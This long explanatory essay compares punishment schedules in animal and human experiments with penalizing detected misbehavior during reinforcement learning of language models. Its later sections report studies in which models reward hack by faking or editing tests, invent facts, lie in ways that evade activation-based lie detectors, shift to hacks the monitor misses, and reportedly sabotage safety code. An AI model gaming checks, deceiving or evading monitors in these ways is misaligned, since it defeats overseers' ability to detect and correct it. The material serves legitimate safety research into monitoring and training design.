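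In the clinic, time-out makes it hard to separate the effect of punishment from the effect of withholding the reward. A child who disrupts a class to get attention, for example, loses that attention during time-out. A fair test of a thin schedule has to leave the reward in place for the instances that staff do not punish. Lerman and colleagues came close to this with self-injury. The reward did not depend on how other people reacted, so it probably continued whenever staff did nothing. Four of their five participants relapsed when punishment first became intermittent.

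### Inconsistent discipline

Parents who punish inconsistently differ from an experimenter using a ratio schedule because, when they do not punish, they may ignore the misbehavior, laugh at it or give in to the child. Inconsistency can therefore combine less frequent punishment with occasional reward, and either could make misbehavior persist.

Parents and children also influence each other. If aggressive children tend to have inconsistent parents, the inconsistency may have encouraged the aggression, or a difficult child may have worn the parents down until they punished only occasionally. Experiments that assign children to different treatments can separate these possibilities, but only for short periods and mild misbehavior.

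Deur and Parke's 1970 experiment combined intermittent punishment with reward. Boys who heard a buzzer after some hits on a doll and earned a reward for the others later kept hitting it longest. In 1972 the same psychologists again found that consistent punishment worked better, as boys stopped hitting the doll sooner when every hit was punished than when only some were. These experiments measured how long a boy went on hitting a toy in a laboratory with an adult's permission, which is very different from fighting at school.

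Acker and O'Leary came closer to ordinary family life by studying how mothers responded to toddlers who misbehaved to get attention. They reported in 1996 that toddlers whose mothers reprimanded some of this behavior and rewarded the rest with friendly attention misbehaved more and were more upset than toddlers whose mothers reprimanded it every time. The friendly attention may have done more harm than the missing reprimands. A reprimand is also a form of attention, so a mother who alternates between scolding and warmth never withholds the reward.

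Whether a history of occasional reward makes children's or patients' misbehavior harder to eliminate is less clear. In *Responding maintained by intermittent reinforcement*, Lerman and colleagues (1996) worked with adults with intellectual disabilities and long-standing problem behavior. They rewarded the behavior every time in one stage and only some of the time in another, and tested extinction after each. Extinction worked about as fast after intermittent reward as after continuous reward. The partial reinforcement extinction effect may not have appeared because the adults had probably received occasional reward for the same behavior for years, and a short period of continuous reward may not have erased that history. Hilton's rats, by contrast, had no earlier experience of the noise they learned to fear.

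*How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD*, a 2020 review, considers the idea that children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder gain less persistence from partial reward and occasional punishment because prolonged frustration interferes with their learning. It found only limited evidence for this, from one direct study and one indirect one. It advises caregivers to reward as consistently as they can, but also to require gradually more for each reward so that the child gets used to frustration and learns to persist. It found better, though mixed, evidence that these children are slower to adjust when consequences change, and it recommends telling them the rules beforehand.

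### Adults working for money

Adults in experiments can earn and lose money, which allows tests more like those with hungry rats. Scobie and Kaufman (1969), in *Intermittent punishment of human responding maintained by intermittent reinforcement*, paid adults to press a key under two schedules. One paid for the first press after an average of about 30 seconds, and the other paid after an average of 210 presses. Each schedule ran with and without electric shocks, which followed the first press after an average of about ten seconds.

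Some participants received instructions about how their presses earned money. On the interval pay schedule, these people slowed down more and more as the shocks got stronger. On the ratio schedule, they pressed either very fast or very slowly when the shocks were stronger. This all-or-none pattern resembles the one Kaufman found in his five college students three years earlier.

Kaufman's explanation for that pattern, that partial slowing loses too many rewards on a ratio schedule, also fits here. Suppose a participant slows from rapid pressing to one press every ten seconds. If payments and shocks fall due at random, she still collects about 1.7 of the two payments a minute available on the interval schedule, while her shocks drop from nearly six a minute to about 3.8. She loses 15 percent of the money but avoids more than a third of the shocks, and a person who dislikes the shocks more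 has reason to slow further. On the ratio schedule, one press every ten seconds would earn one payment every 35 minutes.

People who received minimal instructions slowed down when the shocks were strong, but the slowing did not clearly differ between the two pay schedules. The calculation therefore describes people who know how they are paid, and may fit less well for people who have to learn this from experience. A comparison with rats that ignores instructions could overstate or understate how similar the two species are.

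Participants also responded more slowly when shocks began, then sped up again while the shocks continued, as Rachlin's pigeons had done under mild punishment. This recovery happened within a single session, so it does not show how participants would have behaved after weeks of shocks.

Rare punishment can still slow adults down. In Bradshaw, Szabadi and Bevan (1979), *The effect of punishment on free-operant choice behavior in humans*, three women pressed a button for money on five interval schedules that paid at different rates. On alternate days, one press in 34 on average also cost them money. Pressing was slower on those days under all five schedules. Like Azrin's pigeons, the women were rewarded on interval schedules and punished on a ratio schedule, the combination that makes slowing down most worthwhile.

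### Frequent small penalties or rare large ones

A tax office or employer with a limited budget can inspect often and fine lightly, or inspect rarely and fine heavily. In theory, both policies can cost an offender the same, since a 50 percent chance of a $2 fine and a 1 percent chance of a $100 fine both average $1 per violation. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that heavy fines could substitute for inspections, which are expensive. People who dislike risk should fear the rare, heavy fine more.

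In four experiments, 816 students and online participants repeatedly faced temptations to break a rule. They broke it less under frequent inspections with small fines than under rare inspections with large fines, even though the expected cost was equal. The difference was greater among people who had broken the rule more often before enforcement began. It persisted when the researchers announced the size of the fine in advance, and it was larger when the inspections with large fines were very rare.

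The usual explanation is that people who learn from experience rely on a small number of recent outcomes. Suppose someone decides by remembering their last five violations. If each violation has a 1 percent chance of a fine, there is a 95 percent probability that none of the five led to one, so breaking the rule seems safe. If the chance is 50 percent, that probability falls to about 3 percent. A large fine does little to deter someone who rarely has one to remember. The 2023 planet game by Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues fits this explanation, since players avoided the punished planet less when its attacks were rare and severe than when they were frequent and mild, at the same expected loss per click.

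Ido Erev, a psychologist at the Technion in Israel, and colleagues applied this reasoning to exam cheating in 2010. Proctors often begin an exam by drawing a map of where students sit, which helps the university prove serious cheating later but takes the proctors' attention away from the room. Seven courses each held their final exam in two rooms. The proctor in one room drew the map at the start, while the proctor in the other waited about 50 minutes and so was free to deter small infractions early on. Students then rated the amount of cheating compared with other exams, and in all seven courses those in the room with the delayed map reported less. The ratings are only impressions, and the experiment did not equate the expected penalties, but the results suggest that an easy change in proctors' attention may matter more than preparing for a severe penalty.

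Here too, averages hide large differences between people. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* divided 267 adults into three groups by how they reacted when one of two actions began to bring attacks. Before the attacks, all three groups valued the two actions about equally. Afterward, only one group, of 70 people, clearly valued the safe action more, and its members were also the ones who correctly worked out which action caused the attacks. An explanation would presumably have helped most of the others, but not all. In the 2023 experiments by Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues, many of the players who kept choosing the punished planet after hearing the rule did so even though their beliefs and their valuation of the two options had changed.

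Speeding tickets give an idea of how delayed punishment works when the reason for it is clear. A camera ticket may arrive well after the offense, but it lists the place, time and speed. In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2020) used speed camera records covering the driving histories of more than a million cars over several years. To isolate the effect of a ticket, they compared drivers just above the speed that triggers a ticket with drivers just below it (a regression discontinuity design), and also tracked cars before and after a ticket. After a ticket, the rate of speeding fell by a third and the rate of repeat offenses by 70 percent. Higher fines had little additional effect.

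This study has a much larger sample than almost any other in the human literature, and its result fits the view that people learn more from being caught than from the size of the penalty. However, it did not compare frequent with severe punishment at equal cost. All the drivers faced the same cameras, and a ticket may work partly by showing a driver where the cameras are.

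## What does a penalty on detected cases do to a learning algorithm?

A developer who wants to penalize an AI system for misbehavior will catch only some of it, because checking everything the system does would cost too much. Many developers train such systems by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the system's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action it could take. The algorithm samples the policy to produce a batch of episodes, such as attempts at a programming problem, and scores each one. It then makes the actions in better-scored episodes more likely and those in worse-scored episodes less likely, and repeats this with a new batch.

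A language model might, for example, write a program that fakes its own test instead of solving the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, consider a developer with a cheap check that such a program can fool and a stronger check that is too expensive to run on every attempt. The developer can run the stronger check on some attempts and penalize the fakes it finds. The detection rate is the share of misbehaving attempts the developer finds.

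### The break-even detection rate

Suppose that an episode of misbehavior scores u if it goes undetected and d if the developer detects it, and that honest work scores h. With a detection rate of p, the average score of misbehavior is

average score of misbehavior = (1 − p) × u + p × d

This is lower than the score of honest work when

p > (u − h) ÷ (u − d)

The numerator is how much more reward undetected misbehavior gets than honest work, and the denominator is how much reward misbehavior loses when the developer detects it. With u = 1, h = 0.6 and d = −1, the threshold is 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2. At a detection rate of 20 percent, misbehavior averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the same as honest work.

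Detectors also flag some honest work. If a detector flags one honest episode in ten and the developer gives it the same penalty, the average reward for honest work falls to 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.44. The detection rate needed to keep the average reward for misbehavior below 0.44 therefore rises to 0.56 ÷ 2, or 0.28.

Heavier penalties lower the threshold, but false alarms limit how far it can fall:

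| Score when flagged | Threshold without false alarms | Threshold with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 46% |
| −1 | 20% | 28% |
| −9 | 4% | 13.6% |
| −99 | 0.4% | 10.4% |

In the last column, the threshold never falls below 10 percent, because honest work receives the heavier penalties too. If a detector flags honest work as often as misbehavior, no penalty will make honest work earn more reward on average than misbehavior.

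*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition for automatic checks that score an answer 1 or 0. The condition depends on Youden's index, which is the share of good answers the check accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. For a detector that gives 0 to flagged episodes and 1 to all others, the index equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the paper's model, bad answers gradually disappear if the index is positive and take over if it is negative. If it is zero, training pushes the policy in neither direction. This condition is easier to meet than the threshold above because a bad answer that passes the check scores no more than a good one. More detection is needed when undetected misbehavior earns more reward than honest work.

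Errors also shrink the difference in average score between good and bad answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, showed that a check that accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones leaves 70 percent of that difference. A developer who knows both error rates can correct for this by dividing the scores by 0.7. The correction also magnifies random variation in the scores, especially when the errors are large, because the divisor is then small.

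The threshold also depends on how hard the task is. If honest work nearly always succeeds and earns an average reward of 0.9, a detection rate of 5 percent is enough in the first example. If honest work usually fails and averages 0.1, the threshold is 45 percent. A developer who detects a quarter of all misbehavior could therefore discourage it on easy tasks while reinforcing it on hard ones.

### How fast the policy changes

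A detection rate just above the threshold works, but slowly. Consider a policy that can only work honestly or misbehave, and let π be its probability of misbehaving. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the standard rule. Each update changes the weight of an action in proportion to its probability, multiplied by the difference between its average score and the average score of the whole policy. The policy's average already includes misbehavior, so this difference is (1 − π) times the gap between the two actions' average scores. For two actions, the rule becomes

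change in the log-odds of misbehavior = −L × π × (1 − π) × (honest average − misbehavior average)

The log-odds are the logarithm of π ÷ (1 − π), and L sets the size of each step. The speed is therefore proportional to the gap in average score. The table shows the result for the example without false alarms, with L set to 1 and a policy that starts by misbehaving half the time:

| Detection rate | Honest average minus misbehavior average | What happens to misbehavior |
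|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.20 | rises to 95% after about 124 updates |
| 15% | −0.10 | rises to 95% after about 248 updates |
| 20% | 0 | stays at 50% |
| 21% | 0.02 | falls to 5% after about 1,240 updates |
| 25% | 0.10 | falls to 5% after about 248 updates |
| 40% | 0.40 | falls to 5% after about 62 updates |

With no penalty, misbehavior would reach 95 percent after about 62 updates. A detection rate of 15 percent therefore slows the rise but does not prevent it. By the behavioral definition, the penalty is not a punisher in that case, because the behavior it follows becomes more frequent. False alarms can make an otherwise effective penalty fail. At a detection rate of 25 percent, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent changes the gap from 0.10 to −0.06, so the policy learns to misbehave.

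These figures assume that the algorithm knows the true averages. In practice it estimates them from samples, which is difficult near the threshold. At a detection rate of 21 percent, it would take about 1,660 misbehaving episodes for the typical error in the estimated average to fall to 0.02, the size of the gap. Sampling doesn't necessarily change the final policy, though. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, a 2025 paper, proves for a class of simple problems that an algorithm learning from noisy samples still reaches the best policy. Over T updates, its average shortfall shrinks roughly as ln(T) ÷ T.

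Training also slows down as misbehavior becomes rare, because the factor π × (1 − π) shrinks. At a detection rate of 40 percent, reducing misbehavior from 50 to 5 percent takes about 62 updates, but reducing it from 5 to 0.5 percent takes another 462. Mei and colleagues proved that the basic method cannot avoid this kind of slowdown, even when it is given the true averages.

### Scoring answers against each other

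Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and usually divides the result by the spread of the scores. An answer becomes more likely only if it scored above the group's average.

The size of the penalty also matters on problems where the system has no honest success to compare with its fakes. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, an answer scores 1.2 for passing the test and 0.2 for failing it. Suppose a group contains four fakes and four honest failures. If nobody detects the fakes, the average is 0.7 and each fake scores 0.5 above it. If the developer detects all four and scores them as ordinary failures, every answer scores 0.2 and the policy doesn't change. Scoring each detected fake −0.8 would bring the average to −0.3 and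 put the fakes 0.5 below it, exactly reversing the original incentive. Merely removing the reward for cheating may therefore not reduce cheating on such problems.

Undetected cheating also gains more on hard problems, because each answer is scored relative to its group. In a group of 16 answers, a fake that is the only one to pass has a normalized score of 3.75, while a fake that is one of 12 to pass has a score of about 0.56. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that developers with a limited budget first check the groups in which the fewest answers pass.

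A developer might instead try to make up for rare checks with heavier penalties. With a detection rate of 28 percent, a score of −5.94 for each detected fake gives fakes an average score of −0.8. Li and colleagues proved that if the algorithm only subtracts the group average, the expected update is the same as if the developer had detected every fake and scored it −0.8. This equivalence fails if the algorithm also divides by the group's spread. In a group of eight answers, no answer can then score below about −2.5, however heavy the penalty. As the penalty on one answer grows, the scores of the other seven, including any undetected fakes, approach about +0.35.

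Li and colleagues calculated the net push toward or away from cheating in a group of four faked answers and four honest failures. The push was 0.468 away from cheating when every answer was checked, 0.468 toward it when none were, and 0.016 toward it when checks were rare and the penalty was heavier. Similarly, in the inspection experiments, rare, heavy fines deterred people less than frequent, light ones, apparently because people rely on a few recent outcomes. Here the cause is the scoring method, which limits the effect of a single penalty.

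False alarms also slow the last stage of training under GRPO. In Rad and colleagues' model, if the check never rejects good answers, the share of bad answers eventually falls as 1 ÷ t², where t is the number of updates, so reducing it to a tenth takes about three times as many updates in total. If the check rejects some good answers, the share falls only as 1 ÷ t, and the same reduction takes ten times as many. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group of answers. Without false alarms, nearly every answer in a late group gets the same score, so the spread is tiny and dividing by it magnifies the low score of the rare bad answer. False alarms keep the spread wide, so that low score is magnified less.

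### Detection that depends on the kind of misbehavior

So far the detector has been equally likely to catch any misbehavior, like a punisher that follows responses at random. A real detector usually catches some kinds more often than others, so the policy can learn which kinds are safer, as a rat can learn from a light that marks safe periods. Suppose that half of a system's misbehavior is crude, with a detection rate of 50 percent, and half is subtle, with a detection rate of 10 percent. The overall rate of 30 percent is well above the threshold of 20 percent. But crude misbehavior earns 0 on average and subtle misbehavior 0.8, against 0.6 for honest work, so training removes the crude kind and reinforces the subtle kind. As the crude kind disappears, the overall detection rate falls toward 10 percent. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random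 errors, whose rate stays constant during training, from systematic errors, which depend on the content of the answer and which a model can learn to trigger or avoid. In a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, likewise concluded that the structure of a check's errors matters more than their rate.

### How far the comparison with animals goes

The term "reinforcement learning" comes from the study of animal conditioning. *The New Associationism* (2026) regards reinforcement learning as the part of machine learning closest to operant conditioning, in which consequences shape behavior. *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* (2020) borrowed the idea of punishment directly, adding penalties because most training environments only reward good outcomes. In *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, a neuroscientist who has trained rats and mice for 20 years suggests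 lessons for developers of language models, such as starting early and marking the exact step where the model went wrong.

None of these comparisons seems to cover schedules of punishment, so comparing a detection rate with a punishment schedule relies on inference from two separate bodies of research. There is also some disagreement about the general analogy. *Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning* (2022) argues that current algorithms resemble evolution more than conditioning, because they need far more experience than animals do and learn brittle behavior. Rad and colleagues' equations support part of this view, since they match the equations biologists use for competition between types in a population.

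#### Average cost

Detecting and penalizing a random 20 percent of misbehavior works like a variable-ratio 5 schedule of punishment. Whether the penalty suppresses misbehavior depends on how often it comes, how heavy it is, and how much more reward misbehavior earns than honest work. The same three factors matter in animal experiments, where shock suppresses a response more when it is frequent or strong, and less when the response brings plenty of food.

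Azrin's pigeons settled at a slower rate under occasional shock, whereas the simple policy in the table eventually misbehaves either almost always or almost never. That result is closer to the behavior of Kaufman's students, who either carried on as before or stopped.

Developers often change this by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. With a bonus of strength 0.1, misbehavior in the example would settle at about 27 percent with a detection rate of 25 percent, and at about 2 percent with a rate of 40 percent. Another common addition, a penalty for moving too far from the original policy, also prevents the policy from settling entirely on one behavior. This may be one reason Gupta and Joshi found that random errors can lower a model's final accuracy under such a penalty, as well as slow its learning.

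#### Knowing which act was wrong

Many of the rats and people in Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel's experiments never learned which of their actions caused the punishment. With a learning algorithm, the developer attaches the penalty to a specific episode, so the algorithm does not have to work out which episode caused it. It may still take many episodes to learn which step within the episode caused the penalty.

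People also treat punishment as information about what is right. Ho and colleagues (2015) asked people to train a virtual animal and found that they used feedback more to signal whether an action was correct than to give the learner a reward to maximize. A reinforcement-learning algorithm uses feedback only as a reward to maximize. If a developer expresses mild disapproval by scoring detected misbehavior 0.5 instead of 1, and honest work scores 0.6, misbehavior still scores higher on average as long as the detection rate is below 80 percent.

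#### Delay

AVSAB, a veterinary society concerned with animal behavior, advises pet owners to punish an animal during the act or within one second of it. Delay need not matter to an algorithm that gives the whole episode a single score. In the method that Cai and colleagues describe, one score applies to every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, so a mistake in the first line counts as much as one in the last. But a low score also penalizes the honest steps in a bad episode. This evens out over many episodes, because those steps also appear in good ones, but it slows learning. Scoring the faulty step separately, as *Alignment Fine-Tuning* recommends, would help.

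Other algorithms discount later consequences. With a discount of 0.99 a step, a penalty that comes D steps later is weighted by 0.99^D, which is about 0.37 for a delay of 100 steps. In the main example, detection lowers the score for misbehavior from 1 to −1, a loss of 2 points. If the score of 1 comes at once and the loss comes 100 steps later, the loss counts for only about 0.73 points, and the detection rate above which honest work scores higher rises from 20 to about 55 percent. With a delay of more than about 160 steps, misbehavior would have the higher discounted score even if detection were certain.

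This discount removes the same 1 percent at every step, whereas the percentage changes with delay in the hyperbolic formula that describes animals and people. Unlike the person with the $100 fine, an algorithm that discounts this way will not reverse its preference between an early gain and a later penalty just because both are closer.

#### Fear, frustration and recovery

The simple learner in the example has no fear or frustration. Estes thought that the effect of shock wears off as the animal's fear fades, but this policy changes only when the algorithm updates it. Its history affects its later behavior only through its current probabilities, so a policy that reached a misbehavior rate of 5 percent under constant penalties will respond to later training exactly like one that reached it under occasional penalties. It has no equivalent of the persistence that Brown and Wagner's rats acquired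 from missed meals or gradual shocks, just as the simple error-correction model failed to reproduce the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Large language models are far more complicated and could retain other effects of their training history.

Misbehavior can still return if penalties stop while training continues. In the example, once undetected misbehavior again earns 1 and honest work earns 0.6, the policy's rate of misbehavior rises from 5 percent back to 50 percent after about 62 updates. As *Alignment Fine-Tuning* notes, developers generally fix a model's parameters before release, so this is mainly a risk during further training.

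#### When misbehavior becomes rare

An algorithm can only penalize misbehavior that the policy produces. If a system misbehaves in 0.5 percent of episodes and the developer detects a quarter of those cases, only one episode in 800 brings a penalty. Penalties this rare cause the slowdown described earlier and make the last traces of misbehavior hard to remove. An animal that stops pressing a lever after strong shock has a different problem, since it does not find out when the shocks have stopped.

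The simple policy similarly lasts longer when misbehavior is rarer. After the penalties stop, misbehavior takes about 524 updates to return from 0.5 percent to 50 percent, compared with 62 from 5 percent, because the policy seldom samples the behavior that now earns more reward. Rad and colleagues point out that a policy that gives an answer zero probability can never learn to produce it from rewards. Likewise, if the policy never misbehaves in a particular way during training, the training provides no evidence about whether the detector would have caught it.

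## What happened when AI models were trained with imperfect detectors?

With a simple learning algorithm, whether a penalty removes misbehavior depends on average scores. Researchers have tried similar penalties on language models, mostly to stop reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns reward by exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring, for example with a program that fakes its own test. In these experiments, the outcome depended on both how many hacks the detector missed and which ones.

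### When the detector catches everything

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a puzzle: combine a few numbers to reach a target. The model wrote its answer in one file, and a second file tested it. Because the model could edit both, it could cheat by changing the test or the puzzle. Comparing the files before and after exposes every such edit, so the detection rate was 100 percent.

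The researchers first trained the models to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2 percent of which were cheats. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96 percent of puzzles. The researchers then reduced the reward for a detected cheat from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three penalties kept cheating below 20 percent, and larger penalties reduced it more. Honest solving recovered and kept improving.

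Under the smallest penalty, a detected cheat still earned 0.75, more than an honest failure. This penalty could work because an honest success earned 1 and this model could learn to solve most of the puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before any training, the model ended up solving about 78 percent of the puzzles, and honest work at that level averages slightly more than 0.75. A penalty this small would probably fail on harder tasks.

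Some cheating also carried over to tasks on which the model had never received a penalty. After training without a penalty, 38 percent of the model's solutions that passed the visible tests on a standard set of programming problems were cheats. With larger penalties, the share was 15 percent, still above the 3 percent measured before any training. On a second, harder set, the share fell from 14 percent without a penalty to 3 percent with larger penalties. Another language model judged which solutions were cheats, and it agreed only moderately to substantially with human raters.

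Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a more serious kind of spread in a November 2025 paper on reward hacking in production training. According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary, Claude models that had learned to hack programming tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. Penalizing hacks with an error-free detector limited this spread. Hacks that an imperfect detector misses might have similar effects.

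### Random errors

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested detectors that made errors at random. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the test with its own. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed either test. They ran each condition ten times, each with the training problems in a different order.

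To simulate an imperfect detector, the researchers took the correct labels for which programs were hacks and reversed 10, 30 or 50 percent of them at random. Each program flagged as a hack lost 3 points. More accurate detectors led to less hacking and better honest programming. The researchers calculated that with 10 percent errors, a hack averaged 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25, given that the model solved about 35 percent of the problems.

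With a 30 percent error rate, the same calculation gives 1.4 points for a hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt, so the penalty should not prevent hacking in the long run. This detector nevertheless did at least as well as realistic detectors that had been equally or more accurate before training, but most runs with those detectors ended in hacking.

This experiment comes close to random intermittent punishment, but it does not isolate the detection rate. With 30 percent of the labels reversed, the detector misses 30 percent of hacks and also flags 30 percent of honest programs, so any difference between the conditions could come from either kind of error.

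#### The size of the penalty

Using realistic detectors, Wong and colleagues also tested penalties of half, one and two times the reward for a correct program. Light and infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking. The half-size penalty was too weak because a detected hack still earned 2 points, while an honest attempt averaged about 1.55 at a success rate of 35 percent. At that penalty, hacking would have scored higher on average even with a perfect detector.

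Heavier and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking more. But when the researchers doubled the penalty and scaled it to the detector's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40 percent of runs, which would look successful to a developer who counted only hacks.

#### Easier problems

Hacking also depended on how difficult the problems were. Wong and colleagues trained the model without any penalty on a standard set of problems and on an easier set. The model could initially solve about 20 percent of the standard set, and all ten runs ended in hacking. It could initially solve 49 percent of the easier set, and six of ten runs ended in hacking. In those six, hacking appeared about 70 updates later on average than it did on the standard set.

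On the easier set, a successful hack still scored higher than the average honest attempt, so average scores don't explain why four runs stayed honest. One likely reason is that honest successes were already common when the model first tried a hack. GRPO reinforces a hack only slightly when most of the other answers in its group also pass. The results hardly changed when the researchers extended training from 400 to 800 updates, which suggests that the easier problems didn't just postpone hacking.

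#### Checks that reject good answers

Imperfect checks can also discourage honest work when there is no hacking. Many developers check mathematical answers with fixed rules that compare them with a reference answer. These rules often reject a correct answer written in a different form, which has the same effect on the learning algorithm as a false alarm.

*TinyV* (2025) traced many of these errors to ordinary language in the model's answer or in the reference. It added a step to catch correct answers that the rules had rejected, and training became more effective. Cai and colleagues corrected the scores using an estimated error rate, which they got by having a small language model review rejected answers.

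### When the detector misses particular lies

The most direct test of the detection rate used a lie detector whose errors were not random. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, wrote roughly 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, a finance chief asks an app whether anything unusual has happened recently. The app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and in the deceptive answer the app denies this.

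The lie detector classified answers using the model's internal activity. If it flagged an answer, a reviewer who could recognize lies checked it, so false alarms did not lower the scores of truthful answers. A truthful answer scored 1 point, an undetected lie scored 2, and a detected lie scored −1. Cundy and Gleave used these values to simulate people choosing between answers. They trained a second model to predict the choices and used its predictions as the reward for the first.

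The researchers could vary the detection rate from about 35 percent to 99.8 percent by making the detector more or less strict. When trained with GRPO, the model rarely lied at detection rates above 90 percent, but it lied in more than 85 percent of answers at rates below about 70 percent. The paper's figures for the detection rate at which the model switched to lying range from about 60 to 75 percent.

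The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions. Before this training, the model lied in about 22 percent of its answers. DPO (direct preference optimization) is a training method that learns from a fixed set of paired answers.

| Training method | Detection rate during training | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

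At a detection rate of 57 percent, a lie chosen at random would have averaged about 0.3 points, compared with 1 for the truth. Honesty should have scored higher at any detection rate above one third. The model lied anyway because it learned to produce lies that the detector missed. The detection rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how often the detector would catch the model later.

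#### Training method and drift

With DPO, unlike GRPO, lying rose gradually as the detection rate fell and stayed under 25 percent at realistic rates. A model trained with GRPO tries out its own answers and learns which ones score well, while DPO trains it only on the pairs it receives, so it has little opportunity to learn which lies go undetected. But methods like GRPO usually produce more capable models, so using DPO might mean giving up some performance.

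Cundy and Gleave also varied how far the model could drift from its original version. At a detection rate of about 70 percent, a strong limit on drift pushed lying toward zero under GRPO, while a weak one let it reach about 90 percent. At a detection rate of about 90 percent, the limit mattered much less, and it made almost no difference under DPO. Some of the honesty at moderate detection rates therefore came from the limit. Developers of the largest reasoning models use weaker limits, so the penalty may work less well for them.

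#### False alarms

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers removed the reviewer, so truthful answers that the detector flagged also lost points. Most of the resulting models were honest at detection rates between 80 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, lying became more common again. The detector could catch more than 99 percent of lies only by flagging more than 10 percent of truthful answers.

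Cundy and Gleave suspect this happened because the false alarms gave the model extra information about the detector. The lower average reward for honesty does not explain the result, since with 10 percent false alarms the truth would still average 0.8 points, while a lie would average about −1 at a detection rate of 99 percent. The result may also be partly chance, since one model at 95 percent lied far more than the others.

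This complicates Wong and colleagues' recommendation that developers make detectors more sensitive and accept more false alarms. The advice worked in their own settings, where the most sensitive activity-based detector had a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The best sensitivity probably varies by task.

### When one kind of hack is invisible

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the number puzzle from *Countdown-Code*, using a detector that caught every instance of the most common kind of hack and nothing else. At the start, the model hacked 4.7 percent of the time, and a little under half of these hacks were of the detectable kind.

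The penalty eliminated detectable hacking, but the model ended up hacking undetectably on about 26 percent of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer relying on this detector would have seen no hacking. Similarly, when Dunham shocked gerbils for one act, they did more of one other act, although that act was not another way to earn the same reward.

The undetected hacking also carried over to other tasks. On a modified set of LeetCode programming problems, the penalized models hacked about 39 percent of the time, less than the roughly 63 percent for models trained without a penalty but well above the 11.5 percent before training. These averages come from three runs per condition, and the runs with a penalty varied widely.

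Ward and colleagues repeated the comparison with a very small model, SmolLM2-135M, in six simple tasks. The penalty again nearly eliminated the hacks that the detector could catch, but the rates of other hacks remained high. The researchers chose tasks and detectors for which penalties would fail in this way, so the experiments show that this failure can happen but don't measure how common it is.

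#### Accuracy before and during training

Wong and colleagues tested four language models as judges of whether a program was a hack. Before training, all four performed similarly on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones stayed more accurate as training went on. Models trained with the best judge later solved 19.4 percent of the test problems without hacking, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained with the standard judge.

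The same researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to write short biographies. The scoring rewarded detail, which the model could supply by inventing facts. A detector that read the model's internal activity caught 68 percent of inventions in the examples it was trained on, but only about 30 percent of those during reinforcement learning. Adjusting the detector and using easier biographies reduced invention by only about nine percentage points. Using a more capable language model as judge, with a more sensitive threshold, eliminated the excess invention, a reduction of about 86 points.

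The penalty worked better on medical questions, even though the model was the same and the detectors were similar. On these questions, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Improved versions of both kinds of detector cut this agreement by more than 22 points, to about the rate of a model trained without the loophole.

### Remedies other than a penalty

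Developers can discard flagged answers instead of penalizing them. The model then learns nothing from detected hacks but can still learn from those the detector misses. In Ward and colleagues' six simple tasks, discarding worked about as badly as penalties. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, discarding kept the model from changing its internal activity to suit the detector, but some runs still ended in hacking that the detector missed.

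Ward and colleagues also tested discarding detected hacks when detection was random. They trained Qwen3-32B to imitate records of programming tasks, half of which contained hacks. Discarding a random fifth of the records with hacks left hacks in 44 percent of the remaining records. The resulting model hacked more often than models from most other methods, which hacked in fewer than about 5 percent of tasks. The experiment used no penalty or reinforcement learning, and each method was run only once.

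The researchers' own remedy, gradient routing, leaves the reward unchanged. They add two new sets of parameters to the model. Answers that the detector flags change only one set, which the researchers delete after training. In the number puzzle, the model hacked on as many as 38 percent of attempts during training, but on only about 1.6 percent after the deletion. Undetectable hacks never became common, probably because the model could earn the same reward with detectable ones. Penalizing detectable hacks removes that option, which makes undetectable hacks more attractive.

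Gradient routing does not always work. If the model hacks on every attempt, it produces no honest work to learn from. In some of the simple tasks, the penalty left the model better at the intended task than gradient routing did. In a version of the puzzle where only half the problems allowed hacking, a simpler method called inoculation prompting did equally well. Developers using it tell the model during training that it may or should hack, then remove the instruction afterward.

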